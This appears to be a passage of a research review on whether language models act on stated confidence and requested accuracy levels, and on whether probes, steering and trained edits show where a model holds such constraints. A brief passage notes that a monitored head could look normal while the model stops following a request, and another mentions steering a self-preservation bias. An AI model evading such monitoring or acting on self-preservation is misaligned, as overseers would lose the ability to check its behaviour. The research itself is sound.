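
Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek V3.2, and got a very different result. Their prompts stated a penalty λ for a wrong answer, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for abstaining. A model should then answer when p, its probability of being correct, is at least λ/(1 + λ), which is .5 for a penalty of 1, .91 for a penalty of 10 and .99 for a penalty of 100. The questions came from grade-school mathematics, graduate-level science, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields.

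The models answered almost every question at every penalty. Their verbal confidence, the figure they gave when asked how sure they were, also stayed the same. Only the unchanged rate of answering is a failure to respond to risk, though Wang and colleagues count both. The penalty for an error does not affect the chance that an answer is correct, so a rational model should change its decisions about whether to answer but keep its confidence the same.

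On Humanity's Last Exam with penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-mini reported an average confidence of .67, below the .91 needed to justify answering. Its decisions matched what the threshold rule prescribed for its stated confidence on only 26% of the questions. When Wang and colleagues had a program apply the rule to those confidence figures, GPT-5-mini's average score (divided by the size of the penalty) rose from −.54 to −.09. Telling models to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference.

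Wang and colleagues infer that models have useful estimates of their own uncertainty but fail to act on them, as the unused-ingredients view predicts. The results on Humanity's Last Exam support only part of this. The average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was between 0.47 and 0.85, so the estimates were very poor. Even when the program made the decisions, every model scored below zero, the score for always abstaining. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that a model's internal probability may fit its decisions better than the confidence it states.

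### Task, prompt or model

The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest, because they apply different standards. Kumaran and colleagues asked whether the threshold had any effect on abstention, while Wang and colleagues asked whether decisions were close to optimal. GPT-4o passes the first test but would do badly on the second. Still, a model that abstains more at each higher threshold behaves differently from one that almost never abstains.

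The prompts are one likely cause. Kumaran and colleagues gave the threshold as a percentage and spelled out the comparison, whereas Wang and colleagues gave a penalty, so the model had to work out that a penalty of 10 calls for 91% confidence. The failure of Gemma's first prompt shows that wording alone can matter this much, since the model and questions stayed the same.

But stating the threshold directly is not enough to make a model follow it. Terven and colleagues told Qwen3-14B to answer trivia questions only if its probability of being correct was above a given threshold. It answered 78% of the same 200 questions at a threshold of .60 and 75% at .95. About 43% of its answers at .95 were marked wrong.

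The difference between the tasks may explain this. In the multiple-choice experiment, the prompt listed the candidate answers and abstaining was a fifth choice, whereas in the trivia experiment the model had to produce the answer itself. Kumaran and colleagues also found that a linear probe on Gemma's activations could predict the model's confidence just before it answered, but not at the end of the question, before the options appeared. So in their task, the confidence that governed abstention seems to have come from comparing the options.

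The models also differ, and no one has run the same models on both tasks with both kinds of prompt. The trivia result is the closer comparison for requests such as "at least 90% of this biography must be right", because a biography does not come with a list of candidate facts. That result also agrees with the earlier finding that stating an accuracy level in the prompt had no effect on Mistral-7B before training.

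Qwen3-14B had some usable information about its errors, even though its own decisions barely responded to the threshold. Terven and colleagues showed the model each of its answers, asked whether the answer was true or false, and calibrated the resulting scores on other questions. A program that compared these scores with the threshold released 46.5% of the answers at .60 and none at .90. The model could therefore judge its finished answers, but it is less clear whether the same information exists before it writes them.

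### Training a model to follow a target

Wu and colleagues tried to train a model to act on a requested level of accuracy. The method, Explicit Risk Thresholding, puts a target in each training prompt and rewards the model with the score for that target. The trained model's error rate hardly changed with the target, and they attributed this to noise from training on many thresholds at once.

He and colleagues found a more specific cause. The method used GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that samples a group of responses to each prompt and calculates an advantage for each, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it:

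advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose a group contains one abstention and three errors, with an error costing t/(1 − t).

| Target | Rewards | After subtracting the average | After also dividing by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| .5 | 0, −1, −1, −1 | .75, −.25, −.25, −.25 | 1.73, −.58, −.58, −.58 |
| .9 | 0, −9, −9, −9 | 6.75, −2.25, −2.25, −2.25 | 1.73, −.58, −.58, −.58 |

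The penalty for an error is nine times as large at the higher target, but the division removes the difference. This happens whenever a group contains exactly two distinct rewards. If all the rewards are the same, every advantage is zero. Only groups that contain correct answers, errors and abstentions can preserve the target's effect, and these were rare.

He and colleagues therefore dropped the division. Without it, the penalty grows without limit as t approaches 1, so a few prompts with high targets can dominate training. To limit this, they multiplied all rewards by (1 − t)^b and raised b from 0 to 1 during training. The threshold rule is the same for every b, but the largest penalties shrink as b increases. When they restored the division, the model again behaved almost identically at different targets, which is good evidence for their explanation.

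Two Qwen3 models were trained on 30,000 mathematics and general-knowledge questions with accuracy targets of up to 90%. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, the four-billion-parameter model's abstention rate across eight benchmarks increased from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered increased from about 68% to 81%. The model therefore responded to the target but still fell short of 90% on average.

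The averages combine very different results for mathematics and factual recall. On grade-school mathematics the model met every accuracy target, but it got 92% of the problems right even when it had to answer them all. On a version of SimpleQA it got only 5% right when it had to answer every question. When it could decline, its accuracy fell short of the target by .38 on average, for targets that averaged .45, which implies that fewer than one in ten of the answers it chose to give was correct. He and colleagues say that errors on such questions often reflect missing knowledge, which makes confidence less useful for separating the questions a model can answer from those it cannot. That explains the low accuracy, but a model that followed the target would have declined nearly all of these questions. Recalling the facts in a biography is more like answering SimpleQA questions than solving mathematics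 problems.

Terven and colleagues also trained Qwen3-14B with reinforcement learning and left out the division, but with little success. Training reduced the share of trivia questions the model answered from 79.4% to 27.6%, and the share of those answers that were wrong from 42.9% to 22.1%. But the trained model answered only two percentage points fewer questions at a threshold of .85 than at .65. A comparison model trained with the same prompts but a fixed penalty showed a similar drop, so the small response to the threshold cannot be attributed to a reward that varied with it.

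Experiments by He and colleagues suggest a reason. Terven and colleagues' score is the same as He and colleagues' score with b fixed at 1, and when He and colleagues kept b at 1 throughout training, their model also barely distinguished the targets. In a group that contains only answers, changing t shifts every reward by the same amount, and subtracting the average cancels the shift. But Terven and colleagues trained on only 504 questions, and their results varied widely between three runs, so the amount of training may matter as much as the reward.

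Terven and colleagues had more success with a separate scorer trained to predict whether each answer was correct. A program then released the answers that scored above the threshold. On the 200 trivia questions, it released 46% of answers at a threshold of .60 and 1% at .95, and the error rate among released answers fell from 16% to zero. The control is graded because ordinary code compares the scores with the threshold, so the model that writes the answers never has to represent the threshold. The scorer did worse on a second set of questions, where using it gave a slightly lower average score than always abstaining.

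### Where stated confidence comes from

The programs that turn confidence into decisions rely on judgments the model makes after it has answered. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, studied where in the text such a judgment forms. They showed Gemma 3 27B a trivia question and its own answer, then asked it to rate its confidence in one of ten classes from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

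The model might compute its confidence only when it must state it, or it might compute it automatically while processing the answer and store it for later. Only the second possibility predicts that the model already represents its confidence at the line break directly after the answer, because a transformer cannot look ahead and so has no information at that token that a confidence rating will follow.

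Steering with a confidence vector at the line break raised or lowered the stated confidence, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. Steering at the colon just before the rating also changed the stated confidence, but in layers 30 to 35. Steering at the token after the line break had no effect. The order of the layers suggests that the model computes a confidence estimate at the end of the answer and retrieves it later.

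Patching gave a similar result. When Kumaran and colleagues replaced the answer's tokens with an uninformative average, the stated confidence fell to the lowest class. Restoring the original activation at the line break restored part of that confidence. On high-confidence questions, replacing the line-break activation with one from a low-confidence question lowered the stated confidence more than replacing it with one from another high-confidence question. The line break therefore probably holds more than the content of the answer.

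The recovery was partial, so other routes probably contribute. Stated confidence is often too high, and the experiments do not identify which components cause this. They show where the judgment is available, but the estimate stored there could be either inflated or accurate.

Verbal confidence also reflects more than the probabilities of the answer's tokens. The stored activations explained much of the variation in it that those probabilities did not. In the abstention study, Kumaran and colleagues found that verbal confidence helped predict abstention in all four models, even after they accounted for the option's probability. However, it distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well than the option's probability did, with an AUROC of .53 to .60 against .63 to .75. They also trained a probe to predict correctness from Gemma's activations before the answer. The information it added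 to the two confidence measures did not help predict abstention. The decision to abstain thus seems to follow the model's confidence, even when that confidence is mistaken, without using separate information about whether the answer is correct.

Steering Gemma at the token just before its answer had no effect on the confidence it later stated. If the confidence judgment forms only once the answer is complete, it comes too late to prevent an answer that falls short of the requested accuracy, and the model would need an earlier signal. Cheang and colleagues' probe at the subject's name suggests that an earlier signal of recall exists, but the probe missed most of the errors that the model recalled fluently.

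### A graded threshold or a cautious mode

Training could teach a model to compare its confidence with the requested threshold, or only to become more cautious when a prompt mentions accuracy. The model that Terven and colleagues trained is close to the second case. It answered about 30% of the 200 trivia questions at a threshold of .60 and 25% at .95, and around three quarters of its answers were correct at both thresholds.

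The Mistral-7B model from Factuality-Controlled Generation is harder to classify. It met a requested level of 0.9 in 12.6% of biographies and a level of 1.0 in 23.6%. A model with one cautious style would write much the same biography at both levels, so its success rate could not rise as the request became stricter. The rise of about 20 of the 183 biographies is unlikely to be chance, so the model must have responded differently to the two requests.

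But the model could do so with just two styles, a very short one for a requested accuracy of 1.0 and a longer one for every other level. We would expect the fall from 18.7% at .8 to 12.6% at .9 if it wrote the same kind of biography at both levels. Its average accuracy rose with the requested level, but stopping sooner could also explain that.

The best evidence that training can produce a graded response comes from He and colleagues. They tested their model on competition mathematics with targets spaced .01 apart, sampling 1,024 responses per problem. Abstention rose steadily with the target, apart from small fluctuations, and kept rising up to .95, although the training targets went only up to .90. Wrong answers decreased much faster than correct ones, whereas abstaining at random would have reduced both in equal proportion.

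These are still averages over many responses, so they do not show that the model compares one confidence value with the target on each question. If it did, each question would have a target at which the model switches from answering to abstaining, and the questions it is least sure of would switch first as the target rises. If the model applied a threshold to each claim in a biography, it would include a fact with a confidence of .7 at a target of .5 and omit it at a target of .8, even if the fact belongs in the opening sentence. A model that only ends the biography sooner at higher targets would keep that fact and drop a more certain one near the end.

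### Choosing claims in a longer text

Researchers can count how often a model answers a question with "I don't know", but omissions in a longer text are harder to interpret. If a biography leaves out a marriage date, the model's confidence in the date may have been too low, the marriage may never have been a candidate for inclusion, or the date may have been given low priority. To distinguish these explanations, a researcher has to estimate the model's confidence in facts it left out, for instance by asking about each one separately.

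The decision may also come before the model states the fact. A sentence that begins "She married the painter in" nearly commits the model to a place or a year. If the model forms its judgment only after writing the year, it can add a hedge or a correction, but it cannot delete the year. It could instead write a draft first and then remove the doubtful claims. The comparison would then happen partly in the text, and a probe on the final answer might find only a record of decisions made during drafting.

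If the request sets a threshold t for each claim, the rule for single questions applies to each one. The total expected score is the sum of p − t over the claims, so the model should include every claim with p above t. If the request instead sets the share of claims that must be correct, the model can't decide on each claim separately. With two facts at .95, it can add one fact at .5 and still expect a share of .8. With six facts at .95, it can add three. Whether to include a doubtful fact near the start depends on how many more likely facts will follow, which the model has not yet written.

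Claims in a biography also depend on one another. A model that gives the wrong birthplace may go on to name a school in that town. Its confidence in the school may be high given what it has already written, so a confidence threshold would not catch this second error. Tests that ask single questions cannot reveal this problem, because each answer starts from a fresh prompt.

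## Whether probes and edits show where a constraint is held

Suppose a probe recovers the requested level, c, from the output of one attention head, and shifting that output towards its usual value at c = .9 makes the model's biographies more accurate. A researcher might naturally conclude that this head holds the constraint. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, find that much of the research on how language models work relies on the same reasoning. Researchers pick a candidate location with a heuristic such as a probe, edit the activations there, and, if the behavior changes as expected, treat that as evidence for the location.

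Successful probes and edits may not show where a model holds a constraint, because a probe can detect the constraint in places where the model doesn't use it, and an edit can work in places with no special connection to it.

### What a probe's accuracy can show

A probe is itself a trained model, so a high score may reflect what the probe has memorized. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They trained probes to recover parts of speech from ELMo, an older language model that is not a transformer. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. Grammar is no help with such labels, so a probe can only memorize which word has which one. They then computed

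selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the identity of a word, which is a good clue to its part of speech, is easier to read from the first layer. A researcher who picks the layer with the most accurate probe may therefore pick the one where the probe can most easily rely on such clues.

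A probe for c could take a similar shortcut by relying on the digits in the prompt. A control task could give each requested level a random but fixed target, so that the probe must output, say, .6 whenever .9 is requested and .5 whenever .7 is. If it learns these scrambled targets as well as the real ones, it may only be telling a few numerals apart. Even high selectivity would not prove much, because a model that can do arithmetic presumably represents 90 as greater than 70 whatever the sentence is about. Rewording the request is a better test. "At least 90% must be right" and "at most 10% may be wrong" set the same requirement with different digits. A probe trained on the first wording and tested on the second should predict about .1 if it relies on the digits and about .9 if it relies on the required accuracy.

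Probes can also use position in the answer as a shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether an activation from a model's written reasoning will produce the right answer when patched in elsewhere. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, with an average AUROC margin of .28 in Llama 3.1 8B and .26 in Qwen 2.5 7B. A search for c needs the same precaution. If a model writes shorter biographies for stricter requests, only the lenient requests reach a fifteenth fact, so a probe could predict c from position alone.

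*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the random labels in control tasks make them trivial and unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it has a single label, so the best strategy is memorization. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real one. That would have made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that only the probe, and not the activations, can supply the answers to a random task. Activations identify the word, and the word determines its label. They also identify the numeral in an accuracy request, so low selectivity for c would not show that the constraint is absent.

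High selectivity only guards against memorization, so Barez and colleagues go too far in treating it as a sign that the activations genuinely encode the target property. After training, a strict request may lead the model to plan a short answer, and a probe that detects the planned length could predict c with high selectivity.

A successful probe also tells us little about where a constraint is held. Once a head has added information to the residual stream, every later layer receives it, so a probe may recover c from twenty layers when only one of them wrote it. The later layers may not even use it. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) trained linear probes on Gemma-2-2B that were more than 93% accurate at every layer, yet steering in the early layers had no effect on the output. The model has computed very little by the earliest layers, so the probes there were presumably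 detecting the words of the prompt.

### Shifting the outputs of selected heads

In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) used probes to choose which attention heads to edit in LLaMA-7B, a model with 32 heads in each of its 32 layers. They paired TruthfulQA questions with true and false answers, ran the 5,918 resulting pairs through the model, and recorded each head's output at the last token. They trained one linear probe per head to tell true answers from false ones. Many probes did no better than chance, but the best, for a head in layer 14, was 83.3% accurate.

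They ranked the heads by probe accuracy and shifted the outputs of the best ones at every token while the model wrote its answer:

new output of head h = output of head h + α · σ_h · θ_h

The direction θ_h runs from the head's average output for false answers to its average output for true ones. σ_h is the standard deviation of the outputs along that direction, and α sets the strength of the edit. A larger α made answers more truthful but also made the model reply "I have no comment" more often. Li, Patel and colleagues therefore used the product of the truthfulness and informativeness scores to help choose α and the number of heads, and settled on 48 heads and α = 15.

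The table gives their results in percent. The informativeness figures come from dividing the combined score by the truthfulness score.

| Model | Truthful: before | Truthful: after | Informative: before | Informative: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 31.6 | 49.1 | 97 | 89 |
| Alpaca-7B | 32.7 | 66.6 | 99 | 98 |
| Vicuna-7B | 55.6 | 88.6 | 93 | 84 |

Two comparisons seemed to show that the location mattered. In LLaMA-7B, the combined score was 30.5 without any edit. Shifting the selected heads in random directions barely changed it, to 31.2, while shifting them in the direction from false to true raised it to 42.3. Shifting all 1,024 heads raised it only to 35.4. Li, Patel and colleagues concluded that a subset of heads seems to play an outsized role in truthfulness.

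They also report that the probes were 40 percentage points more accurate than the model's own answers, and they interpret this gap as knowledge the model has but does not express. The two figures are hard to compare because a probe would be right about half the time by guessing, and free-form answers have no such baseline.

### Trained edits at random heads

Wang and Veitch repeated the experiment on Alpaca-7B, a version of LLaMA-7B trained to follow instructions. They added a comparison between the 16 heads with the most accurate probes and 16 random sets of 16 heads. With the edit of Li, Patel and colleagues, editing the heads with the most accurate probes worked much better than editing random heads (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), which often had no noticeable effect.

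This is weaker evidence than it looks that the probed heads are special, because the probe and the edit both come from the same activations. If a head's outputs for true and false answers overlap almost completely, its probe will do badly, and so will the edit, because the difference between the average outputs will be mostly noise. The comparison therefore cannot distinguish a head that has no influence on truthfulness from one for which this method produces a poor edit. To address this, Wang and Veitch looked for the best possible edit at each location.

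They found it by training on pairs of answers to the same question x, one truthful (y⁺) and one untruthful (y⁻). Let π₀ be the original model's probability for an answer and π the edited model's. The edit has shifted the log-odds towards the truthful answer by

m = log[π(y⁺|x) ÷ π₀(y⁺|x)] − log[π(y⁻|x) ÷ π₀(y⁻|x)]

Training uses the IPO objective, which minimizes (m − 1/(2τ))², where m is the shift in the log odds of the truthful answer. The objective sets a fixed target of 1/(2τ) for this shift and penalizes larger ones, which limits side effects. With τ = 0.1, the smallest value tested, the target is 5 nats, which multiplies the odds of the truthful answer by about 150.

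The training also had to act only through the chosen heads. In each layer, a matrix W converts the joined outputs of all 32 heads, o, into the vector that attention adds to the residual stream. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a cheap form of fine-tuning that keeps W fixed and learns a small correction to it. In the rank-1 case, the correction is the product of two vectors, b and a, and attention adds

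(W + b aᵀ) o = W o + (a · o) b

So a rank-1 change to the weights has the same effect as steering. It adds the vector b to the residual stream, with a strength, a · o, that depends on the text. But the residual stream already mixes the contributions of all the heads, so no part of b belongs to any one of them. Wang and Veitch solved this by replacing b with W b:

W o + (a · o) W b = W o + (a · o) Σ_h W_h b_h

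Here b_h is a shift in the output of head h, and W_h is the part of W that applies to that head. Setting b_h to zero for all but the chosen heads makes the edit act only through those heads.

As a benchmark, they trained the same kind of correction with no restriction on the heads. They call this aligning the full model, although it changes only the attention output matrices. It balanced truthfulness and informativeness nearly perfectly, far better than the original edit. Training an edit at only the 16 probed heads worked about as well. Training one at 16 random heads also did in many cases, even though the same random sets had seemed nearly useless before.

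Sixteen heads might be enough to produce any behavior, so Wang and Veitch also trained edits at 24 single heads, again chosen at random. Edits at five of these heads worked as well as the unrestricted correction, and none of the five had a highly accurate probe. If the sample is representative, about 200 of the 1,024 heads would each be enough alone, although with only 24 tested the number could be anywhere from about 70 to 430. This largely explains the result for random sets, because a random set of 16 would contain at least one such head about 98% of the time.

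Nineteen of the 24 heads fell short, so some locations give a researcher more control than others. Probe accuracy did not predict which ones.

Localization can still be defended on one ground. The method restricts b but not a, so the strength of the shift at one head can depend on the outputs of all 32 heads in its layer. An edit at a head with a poor probe could therefore rely on a truth signal from the other heads. Wang and Veitch mention that a constant could replace the variable strength, and testing that version would show whether the edit relies on such a signal.

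TruthfulQA may also be an unusually easy case, since cautious wording alone may earn a good score. Training might be able to produce cautious wording from almost any head, whereas recalling the correct year of a marriage could depend on particular heads. Still, one case in which edits work equally well at random locations is enough to show that a successful edit does not by itself support a claim about location.

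With trained edits, the probed heads' only remaining advantage was slightly better multiple-choice scores, which depend on the probabilities the model assigns to fixed answers. Wang and Veitch suggest that these heads may be special for what the model "knows" but not for what it writes, though they caution that the evidence is not rigorous.

### Whether truthfulness has to cost informativeness

The edit by Li, Patel and colleagues made answers more truthful but less informative. The trained edits largely avoided this loss, so the conflict between truthfulness and informativeness came at least partly from the method. An edit based on a difference of averages pushes every answer in the same direction, even when this leads the model to answer "I have no comment".

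The trained edits do not rule out a conflict between accuracy and detail. A TruthfulQA question usually has a short answer that is both true and informative, while a biography can always include another fact. An edit could help a model recall that fact more reliably or choose a better one, but including a doubtful fact would still risk an error.

The combined score can also hide a conflict between truthfulness and informativeness. If half of a model's answers are "I have no comment", which counts as true but uninformative, and the other half are detailed falsehoods, both scores are 50% and their product is 25%, although no answer is both true and informative. The product is reliable when both scores are close to 100%, because the share of answers that are both true and informative is at least the sum of the two scores minus 100%. For lower scores, researchers should count those answers directly,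 as Lin and colleagues did when they introduced the benchmark.

### Better ways to choose heads

Defenders of localization can reply that linear probes are bad at finding the right heads. Zhan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *REAL*, argue that a head's output mixes features relevant to a behavior with irrelevant ones, and that a linear probe often cannot separate them. For each head, they train an autoencoder that compresses the output into eight codes, each from a list of 32. The training moves truthful answers closer together in the compressed space and farther from untruthful ones. Two small networks then learn which sequences of codes are typical of each kind of answer. A head's score is the networks' AUROC in distinguishing truthful from untruthful answers on held-out examples.

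REAL is in effect a nonlinear probe, so Hewitt and Liang's warning about expressive probes applies to it. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, very few of the 48 heads that REAL ranks highest are among the 48 that linear probes select.

Zhan and colleagues shifted the heads that REAL selected, using the difference between average outputs, and had GPT-5-mini judge the written answers. The scores are percentages.

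| Model and edit | Truthful | Informative | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B-Chat, no edit | 33.3 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| Heads from linear probes | 54.6 | 6.2 | 3.4 |
| Heads from REAL | 77.6 | 27.6 | 21.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, no edit | 76.1 | 22.7 | 17.2 |
| Heads from linear probes | 57.5 | 25.8 | 14.8 |
| Heads from REAL | 80.6 | 39.8 | 32.1 |

Truthfulness and informativeness scores rose in both models, so better edits can improve the two together even without the training that Wang and Veitch used. Informativeness is low throughout because the judge was told to mark short correct answers, such as "No, that's false", as uninformative. For Qwen with REAL, the share of answers that were both truthful and informative could be anywhere from 20% to 40%.

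The largest gain that Zhan and colleagues report, 81.5%, is relative to a weak baseline. On multiple-choice questions, editing the heads selected by linear probes lowered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy from 40.2% to 24.5%. Accuracy with REAL was 44.4%, which is 81.5% higher than with the probe-selected edits but only about 10% higher than with no edits.

None of this answers Wang and Veitch. The main results compare REAL with other methods of selecting heads, not with random heads. The edits in the table are also differences of averages, and Wang and Veitch agree that the choice of heads matters for edits of that kind. The closest thing to a control is a test on other behaviors, such as a bias towards self-preservation, in which steering the five highest-scoring layers had a stronger and more consistent effect than steering the five lowest-scoring layers. But low-scoring layers will tend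 to have noisy averages, so this test has the same flaw as the first comparison with random heads.

LoFiT allows a better test because it trains the shift at each head instead of computing it from averages. In the three Llama models that Zhan and colleagues tested with both methods, when the shifts were computed from averages, multiple-choice accuracy was 4 to 7 percentage points higher with heads chosen by REAL than with heads chosen by linear probes. When the shifts were trained, REAL's heads beat LoFiT's own choice by only about 1.4 points. We should expect the benefit of choosing the right heads to shrink in this way if most of it comes from avoiding bad edits.

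The written answers give more support to REAL. Trained shifts at its heads raised the combined score of Llama2-7B-Chat from 12.7% to 21.4%. So the choice of heads may still matter after training, at least when there are few heads and the judging requires detail. Training edits at random heads on the same task would show how much the choice matters.

Steering the heads chosen on TruthfulQA also improved accuracy on two other datasets, one of them about family relationships. That makes REAL more useful for steering, but it is not evidence that the model holds truthfulness in those heads.

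### Predicting where steering will work

Billa mainly asked whether researchers can predict how well steering will work before they try it. The proposed predictor uses the logit lens, which applies the model's final scoring matrix to the residual stream at an earlier layer, as if the computation had ended there. At each layer, Billa measured how often the highest-scoring token was the correct next word. Across 24 concepts with two possible answers each, the highest rate at any layer strongly predicted how far steering could change the output, with rank correlations of .86 to .91 in five models.

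The explanation is that the scoring step, C, is approximately linear. If a researcher adds a vector d to the activation h, then

C(h + d) ≈ C(h) + C(d)

Steering should therefore work when C(d) gives the intended token a high score. In Gemma-2-2B, a vector meant to change "London" to "Paris" worked at layer 22 but had no effect at layer 13, the middle layer that researchers often choose by default.

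The correlations partly reflect the difference between concepts that steering can affect and those it cannot affect at all. Among concepts where the logit lens was right more than 10% of the time, the correlations fell to about .5 in two of the smaller models but stayed at .84 or above in three others. The method also failed in some cases, such as geography questions in Gemma-2-2B, where the layer it recommended gave 0.1% of the best layer's effect.

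Billa's results are another reason to distinguish the layers where steering works from the layers where information is held. A nonlinear probe could recover the next item in sequences such as days of the week with 91% accuracy at layer 5 of Gemma-2-2B, but the logit lens recovered none of them in layers 0 to 15. Information can be present many layers before steering works, and steering works best at the layer from which the added vector most directly affects the output. A failed edit in an early layer is also weak evidence that the information is absent there, because the added vectors were differences of averages and a trained edit might have succeeded.

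Extending the method to accuracy requests would be difficult, since it relies on single-token answers and no one token means "strict". A strictness vector might most directly raise the probability of the token that ends the answer, or of words like "around" and "about". Steering would then work best where it makes answers shorter or vaguer, and a researcher who chose the layer by its effect on accuracy could end up controlling brevity instead.

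### Control and location

Wang and Veitch point out that "localized" can mean different things. In the weakest sense, a behavior is localized wherever an edit can change it, so any successful edit establishes localization by definition. In the strongest sense, the location is unique, or at least necessary for the behavior. They see no useful sense in which a behavior is localized to a place where edits work no better than at a random one.

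Which sense matters depends on the purpose. A developer who wants more accurate biographies only needs an edit that works without losing too much detail, even though the model could normally follow accuracy requests using entirely different heads. But someone who monitors one head to see what standard a model is applying needs that head to be necessary for following the request. Otherwise the model could stop following it while the head's output looked normal. A similar problem arises in unlearning, the attempt to remove knowledge from a trained model. *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (Lee, Hwang et al., 2025) challenges the assumption that local parameters indicate where removal will be effective.

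Activation patching provides better evidence about location than a trained edit does. A trained edit can make a head output something it never computes by itself, which may be why so many heads are sufficient. Patching copies in a value that the model computed under a different request. If a head carries no information about c, patching its output from a strict run into a lax one should not make the answer stricter. Patching can also mislead. Wang and Veitch cite earlier work in which patching part of an activation had its effect through pathways that are normally dormant.

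Any comparison with random heads should also give the random heads edits of equal quality. Moon and colleagues' comparison of their best length units with their worst does not do this. If trained edits at one head consistently improved accuracy more than trained edits at random heads, with length held fixed, that head would be an unusually good place to control accuracy. To show that the head holds the requested level, a researcher would also need evidence from the unedited model. The head's output would have to vary with c across different wordings of the request, and removing that variation would have to stop the answers from following c while leaving the model's other uses of numbers intact.

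## What training changes in the parameters

The open question is about a model's parameters, but most of the evidence so far is about its activations. Because the parameters are the same for every prompt, they can encode only how the model identifies the requested level, c, and applies it to the answer.

Training makes that machinery easier to isolate. If θ is the list of all the weights before training and θ′ is the list afterwards, then any new ability to follow c must come from the difference,

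Δ = θ′ − θ

though it may also depend on weights that did not change. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Factuality on Demand*, the paper that introduced Factuality-Controlled Generation, fine-tuned every parameter of Mistral-7B, so Δ could have seven billion nonzero entries. Many of these probably have nothing to do with accuracy. For example, GPT-4 merged the remaining facts into the paragraphs that served as training answers, so Mistral also learned something of GPT-4's way of joining facts.

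### Measuring which weights moved

The simplest method is to compare each weight matrix W with its trained version W′:

relative change = ‖W′ − W‖ ÷ ‖W‖

Here ‖W‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. This requires only the two copies of the model.

Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *MulDimIF*, made this kind of comparison after training six models, none larger than 14 billion parameters, to follow instructions. They used GRPO on 7,906 prompts and rewarded each response by the number of constraints it satisfied. The constraints covered content, format, language and length (for example, "at most 50 words"), and a program could check all of them. On 1,200 test prompts, Llama-3.1-8B's score rose from 36% to 88%, and the other five models gained between 21 and 49 points. On IFEval, a benchmark from another group, Llama's score rose from 71% to 79%.

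The largest relative changes were in the attention modules and were spread fairly evenly across the layers. Ye and colleagues conclude that the gains come largely from attention. They also show examples in which the words that state a constraint, such as "5 words", had more influence on the output after training.

The size of a change is weak evidence of its importance. Adam, the usual algorithm for training language models, rescales the gradients so that most weights move by similar amounts at each step, however much they matter for the task. Matrices with small weights can therefore show large relative changes. Ye and colleagues do not report restoring the old attention weights to see whether the gains disappeared.

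Following an accuracy request must involve attention, since only attention can carry the target c from the prompt to later positions. But the original model may already have heads that do this. Word limits are the closest of these constraints to an accuracy target, because both require the model to apply a number from the prompt. However, a model can follow a word limit by counting the words it has written, while following an accuracy target also requires estimating which claims are correct.

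### Putting components back one at a time

A transplant gives the original model the trained version of some set of components, S:

transplanted model = θ + Δ_S

Δ_S equals Δ inside S and is zero elsewhere. If the transplanted model follows c, the changes in S are enough to produce the behavior. The reverse test restores the original weights in S and keeps the other trained weights, giving θ′ − Δ_S. If the model then stops following c, the changes in S were necessary.

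Either test can mislead when used alone. Suppose training changed one head so that it carries c to the start of each new fact, and one MLP so that it compares c with the model's confidence. Transplanting either change alone would do nothing, so a researcher might conclude that neither matters. Restoring either one would remove the control entirely, so the researcher might conclude that each holds the whole constraint. Only transplanting both would show that they work together. If training instead gave two heads the same function, restoring one might have no effect.

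These tests can also damage the model, because a trained component may depend on changes to other components. A researcher would have to check that the mixed model still writes normal biographies when the prompt contains no accuracy request. No published study appears to have run these tests on a model trained to follow a requested level of accuracy.

### Training only chosen components

Researchers can also freeze most of the model and train only certain components. If the model learns the behavior, those components are able to support it, but ordinary training might still put it elsewhere. Wang and Veitch's edits at single random heads suggest that many locations would work.

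Work on editing facts found a similar problem earlier. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, studied 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, completed correctly. They located each fact by causal tracing, a form of activation patching. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", the model gives "Seattle" a probability of .923. Adding random noise to the subject's name lowers this to .001. The researcher then restores the original activations at one place and measures how much of the probability returns:

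tracing effect = (p_restored − p_noised) ÷ (p_original − p_noised)

An effect of 1 means restoring those activations fully recovers the answer. Hase and colleagues then used ROME, a method that makes a rank-1 change to one MLP matrix, to replace each fact with a false one. If the traced location were the best place to edit, edits should be more successful at layers with larger tracing effects.

The tracing effect was a poor predictor of editing success. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME, the correlation between the two was −.13. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%. Hase and colleagues found similar results with other editing methods and models.

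Part of the reason may be that ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation in success for tracing to explain. This makes the result weaker evidence against causal tracing, but it also confirms the main point, because edits worked at layers where tracing found little sign of the fact.

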